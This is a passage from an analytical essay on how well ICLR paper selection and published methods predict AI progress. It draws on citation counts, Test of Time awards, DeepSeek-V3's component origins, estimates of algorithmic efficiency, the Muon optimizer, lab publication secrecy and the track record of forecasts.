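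Rejected papers received about 412,000 citations in total, against about 318,000 for orals and spotlights combined, calculated by multiplying each group's mean by its number of papers. This doesn't show that the reviewers ranked the papers wrongly, because there are more than ten times as many rejected papers and many of them were revised and published elsewhere. But anyone who ignored everything ICLR rejected would miss a lot of work that other researchers later used.

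These figures are only a rough guide. The table pools papers of very different ages, and the compilation's lists of top papers omit 2015 and 2016. The 2015 list would include the attention, VGG and Adam papers. The compilation also labels word2vec an ordinary poster.

### What else could explain the pattern

Well-known authors get more attention from both reviewers and readers, so the two groups can seem to agree about a paper's quality when both are responding to its authors' reputation. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues found that ICLR's decisions favoured certain institutions even after controlling for paper quality. In 2015 reviewers could still see authors' names, and the attention paper listed Bengio, a founder of the conference, so its selection as an oral can't count as a blind judgement. However, word2vec didn't get into the conference track even though it came from Google.

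Preprints make it even harder to tell whether reviewers recognized important papers on their own. Reviewers could have known VGG's contest results by the time they scored it, so a high score might reflect an opinion already formed in the field. An oral presentation also brings a paper more readers, and some of them will cite it.

Citfations may also be a poor measure of a paper's importance. In the same compilation, the word2vec paper at ICLR has 47,498 citations and the NeurIPS follow-up has 47,769, so credit for what most people regard as one method is split almost evenly. *10 Years of word2vec* says that researchers cited the word2vec papers and neglected the earlier literature behind them. The ICLR reviewers had made more or less the same complaint about the original paper. An engineer who trains a model with Adam every day may never write a paper that cites it.

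### Ten years later

Each year, ICLR's organisers give Test of Time awards to the papers from about a decade earlier that they think have had the most lasting influence. The awards help check which papers proved important, using judgement as well as citation counts.

The first round of the award covered 2013 and 2014. ICLR (2024) gave the award to the variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its data and can generate new examples from it. The runner-up was a paper showing that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image-recognition network. Word2vec received neither honour, although it has more citations than either paper. NeurIPS had honoured the follow-up to word2vec a few months earlier, in 2023, but it is unclear whether this affected ICLR's decision, because ICLR's announcement doesn't discuss word2vec.

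ICLR (2025) gave its Test of Time award for 2015 papers to Adam, with attention as runner-up. VGG was not named, and the Vision Transformer won't be eligible until 2031. Of the four eligible methods, two have been recognised by ICLR and a third has been recognised elsewhere. The award ranked Adam above attention, although at the 2015 meeting attention had an oral presentation and Adam a poster. Both papers honoured in 2024 are also listed as posters in the citation data.

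ICLR (2026) picked two papers from 2016, DCGAN, an early system for generating realistic images, and DDPG, which let neural networks learn continuous movements such as those of a robot arm. The announcement acknowledges that image generation has since moved from DCGAN's family of techniques to diffusion models. A paper can evidently be chosen for starting a field, even if the field later drops its method.

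We can't judge from the awards how reliable the early signals were, because the judges start from papers already known to have mattered. Measuring how well selection as an oral predicted a paper's importance in 2015 would require following all of that year's orals, including the forgotten ones. In the citation table, half of ICLR's orals have fewer than 24 citations, which suggests that many are forgotten, though some of those are recent.

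### The odds for a single paper

Suppose that 5 of the 5,355 papers ICLR accepted in 2026 eventually prove as important as the methods above, and that each of the 224 orals is ten times as likely to be one of them as each of the other 5,131 papers. If p is the chance for an ordinary paper, then:

224 × 10p + 5,131 × p = 5

This gives a 0.07% probability that a given paper is important, or 0.7% if it is an oral. About 1.5 of the five important papers would be orals, so a reader who followed only the orals would miss three or four of them and read more than 220 other papers.

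The factor of ten is a guess, but the citation data suggest that it is plausible. From 2017 to 2025, ICLR's most cited submission of the year was an oral three times (counting the "top 5%" label of 2023 as an oral), another accepted paper five times, and a withdrawn paper once. Only 4.5% of accepted papers were orals, so an oral was about 13 times as likely as another accepted paper to be the most cited of its year. Eight accepted papers are too few to tell whether the true figure is closer to 5 or 30.

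The size of the factor makes little difference. With a factor of 50, each oral would still have only a 1.5% chance of being one of the important papers, and if all five important papers were certain to be orals, the chance would be 5 in 224, or 2.2%.

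## What published methods can tell a forecaster about AI progress

Any one accepted paper is unlikely to contribute to a later AI model, but a forecaster can also start with a finished model and trace its parts back to the papers that introduced them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) did this for two large language models from 2024 with unusually detailed technical reports, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. It listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett chose them based on whether the developers had used them, not how often other researchers had cited them.

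### Where DeepSeek-V3's parts came from

Seventeen of the 36 innovations went into DeepSeek-V3. These ten show the range:

| Component | What it does | First public | Published at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into common pieces | August 2015 | ACL 2016 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | June 2017 | NeurIPS 2017 |
| AdamW | Updates the parameters | November 2017 | ICLR 2019 |
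| ZeRO | Divides the optimizer's stored numbers among chips | October 2019 | SC 2020 (supercomputing) |
| Rotary position embedding | Marks word order | February 2021 | *Neurocomputing*, 2024 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Trains the model to supply missing text | July 2022 | Preprint only |
| Zero-bubble pipeline | Cuts the time chips spend waiting for each other | October 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Runs only a few specialised parts of the network for each word | January 2024 | ACL 2024 |
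| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | April 2024 | ICML 2024 |
| Latent attention | Compresses the keys and values that attention stores | May 2024 | Company report only |

ICLR accepted two of the 17 (AdamW and the zero-bubble pipeline) and three of all 36. Only the pipeline paper seems to have become public through ICLR, on its submission site. On this evidence, ICLR is one good venue among several, but not usually where such methods first appear.

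The catalogue slightly understates ICLR's influence because Barnett credits the paper that introduced each component, not the earlier work it built on. For example, the 2014 attention paper has no entry, although the Transformer depends on it. VGG and the Vision Transformer are image models, so they don't belong in a list of methods for training on text.

Most of these 17 methods were public long before DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and even multi-token prediction had been public for eight months. But DeepSeek developed five of the methods itself. It first described latent attention in its report on DeepSeek-V2, a model that already used it, so the method wasn't public before its first use.

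A forecaster can't narrow the search to expensive research either. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, on one machine with eight chips. Those in the multi-token paper took nearly 10,000 times as many. About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted within the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model of 2019. (These figures cover published experiments only. They leave out failed attempts, and often the larger tests that later persuaded developers to adopt a method.)

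### How much compute better methods save

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of better methods improved performance as much as using about 2.8 times the compute. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed even more to performance than better methods had.

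Ho and colleagues' estimate of the halving time is very uncertain. Their preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but the NeurIPS version gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over the wider range, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 1.5 to 64 each year.

If the central estimate is right, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain by replacing modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time. These components included the optimizer and the way the network marks word positions. Most of the modern versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the previous standard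 recurrent network, had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for components they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. At an easy target for prediction error, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At a harder target, it needed about a twenty-ninth. Extending both curves to the compute of a large model in 2023 gave these gains:

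| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both bring larger gains to developers with more compute. The total would have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000. It is also a very long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers.

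The result also creates a problem for anyone who extrapolates a single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

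A commenter in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objected that the study's experiments covered only six components, and listed many newer ones from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The objection is fair when the study is used to judge current research. It is weaker against the study's account of the past, which ends in 2023, before most of the listed methods existed.

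Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, covered later years and varied the training text as well. They combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. So recipes improved by about 24% a year, and recipes and data together by about 90%. That is well below the rate that Ho and colleagues found, though Patel and Han measured something different, at a small scale.

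Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on new network designs and optimizers was to make larger training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. Adam is a good example. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer changed training efficiency by less than a factor of two, but they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD once each update used more than 128 examples. Large batches let developers spread a training run across thousands of chips, so the efficiency figure leaves out much of what Adam contributed.

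Economists have begun to include the link between methods and scale in their models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks algorithmic progress might slow a lot if training compute stopped growing, but notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, foresees no bottlenecks.

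### Why a first paper can hide a method's value

Suppose that an old method's prediction error, not counting the part that no model can remove, is p·C⁻ᵃ after training with compute C. A new method's error is q·C⁻ᵇ, where b is larger than a. The new method matches the old one with a smaller amount of compute, C′, for which q·C′⁻ᵇ = p·C⁻ᵃ. C′ therefore grows only as C to the power a/b, and the saving, C divided by C′, grows like this:

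saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, compute grew 4.1-fold a year while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by 63% a year. These rates imply that the advantage scales as compute to the power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles it.

A new method with the same exponent might need twice as much compute as its rival in its first paper's experiment. If that experiment used 10¹⁶ calculations, the method would match its rival at about 7 × 10¹⁶. At 10²², roughly the scale of a large model in 2023, it would be ahead by a factor of about 60. A reviewer who saw only the first experiment would have good reason to reject the paper.

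The Vision Transformer outperformed residual networks only when it was trained on Google's huge image collection. A university group with the same idea but fewer images might have published only results in which it lost to residual networks, or published nothing.

### Muon, an optimizer that began outside the conferences

A method's advantage can also shrink as models grow, as may be true of Muon, an alternative to AdamW. Muon's history also shows that a conference date can mean little.

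Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon in public during the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight chips. Muon was used to set the contest's third record in October 2024, and Jordan described it in a blog post that December. The contest is useful to forecasters because entrants publish their code and the target stays the same. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarizes METR's classification of 77 of the contest's records by where the ideas came from. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, uses the contest to measure how fast training costs fall.

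Adam scales the step for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a layer's whole table of weights at once. Any such update is a sum of independent directions, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon brings all their strengths close to 1, so the network also learns from the weak directions.

Calculating the strengths exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that uses only multiplication and addition. A simple version replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over three rounds, a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98, but a strength of 0.01 reaches only 0.08 after five rounds. Jordan's formula multiplies small strengths by about 3.4 per round, but the final values scatter around 1. *Polar Express*, a May 2025 preprint by Noah Amsel and colleagues, works out the best formula for each round separately and gets closer to 1 in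 the same number of rounds.

*Polar Express* was an ICLR 2026 paper. By then, Moonshot had already trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon called MuonClip, which stops attention scores from growing out of control. The commenter who criticised Gundlach's study notes in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that this run got through 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without any sudden jumps in error. Someone who followed only ICLR would have learned of Polar Express about nine months after Kimi K2's release.

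Muon's savings are less clear. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Later that year, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared ten optimizers after tuning each with equal care. The best optimizers of Muon's type trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen's group attributed many of the larger claims to badly tuned AdamW baselines. If the decline continued, the advantage would be gone well before a trillion parameters. Checking this at that size would take a second full training run with AdamW, which hardly anyone could justify paying for.

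### What laboratories keep to themselves

Moonshot published an explanation of its optimizer, but the leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the network's design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, so a forecaster who reads one on the day it appears is already half a year behind. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, so their publication policies strongly affect what a forecaster can learn. The catalogue also can't include anything that closed laboratories invented but never described.

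Published methods may leave out data such as a laboratory's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

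*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the OpenAI data, covers 13 models tested on the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks public information largely explains the change. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. That is plausible, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models in similar terms. But this account explains the timing and includes no method that a forecaster could have found in a conference programme.

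The jump may also mean less than it appears to. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Two broad indices of model capability show no matching jump. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work something out, while loss measures only one token at a time.

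Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes.

### Forecasts checked against results

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether human experts and language models could tell from descriptions which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had scored better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time on those ideas, and 77% across all subjects. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance. So descriptions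 of methods contain some information about which will succeed, even though the experts couldn't use it. But picking the better of two ideas is much easier than picking the five important papers out of 5,355.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at ICLR or five other leading venues about progress in the field as a whole. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two events should be fairly close together, so the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

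In a similar survey in December 2024, the median author expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type mathematical problem in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. This is only one question, and nearly everybody got it wrong, but it shows that people who write the papers can be wrong by decades about where the research is leading.

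Todd scored a range of forecasts over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

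These results favour trends over expert intuition. Trends also reflect unpublished methods, because a secret technique still affects a model's test scores. A forecaster can check trends, too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes fitting several curves to four measures of capability and testing how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its main index since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

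Reading papers is most useful at such a turning point, when the old trend is about to fail and the new one has only a few data points. Todd explains that the early forecasts were too low largely because nobody could be sure in early 2025 that the faster trend would last, so they often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A DeepSeek preprint from January 2025 described how reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. It showed what was driving the new trend and that any well-equipped laboratory could now copy the method, though it couldn't show how long such gains would continue.
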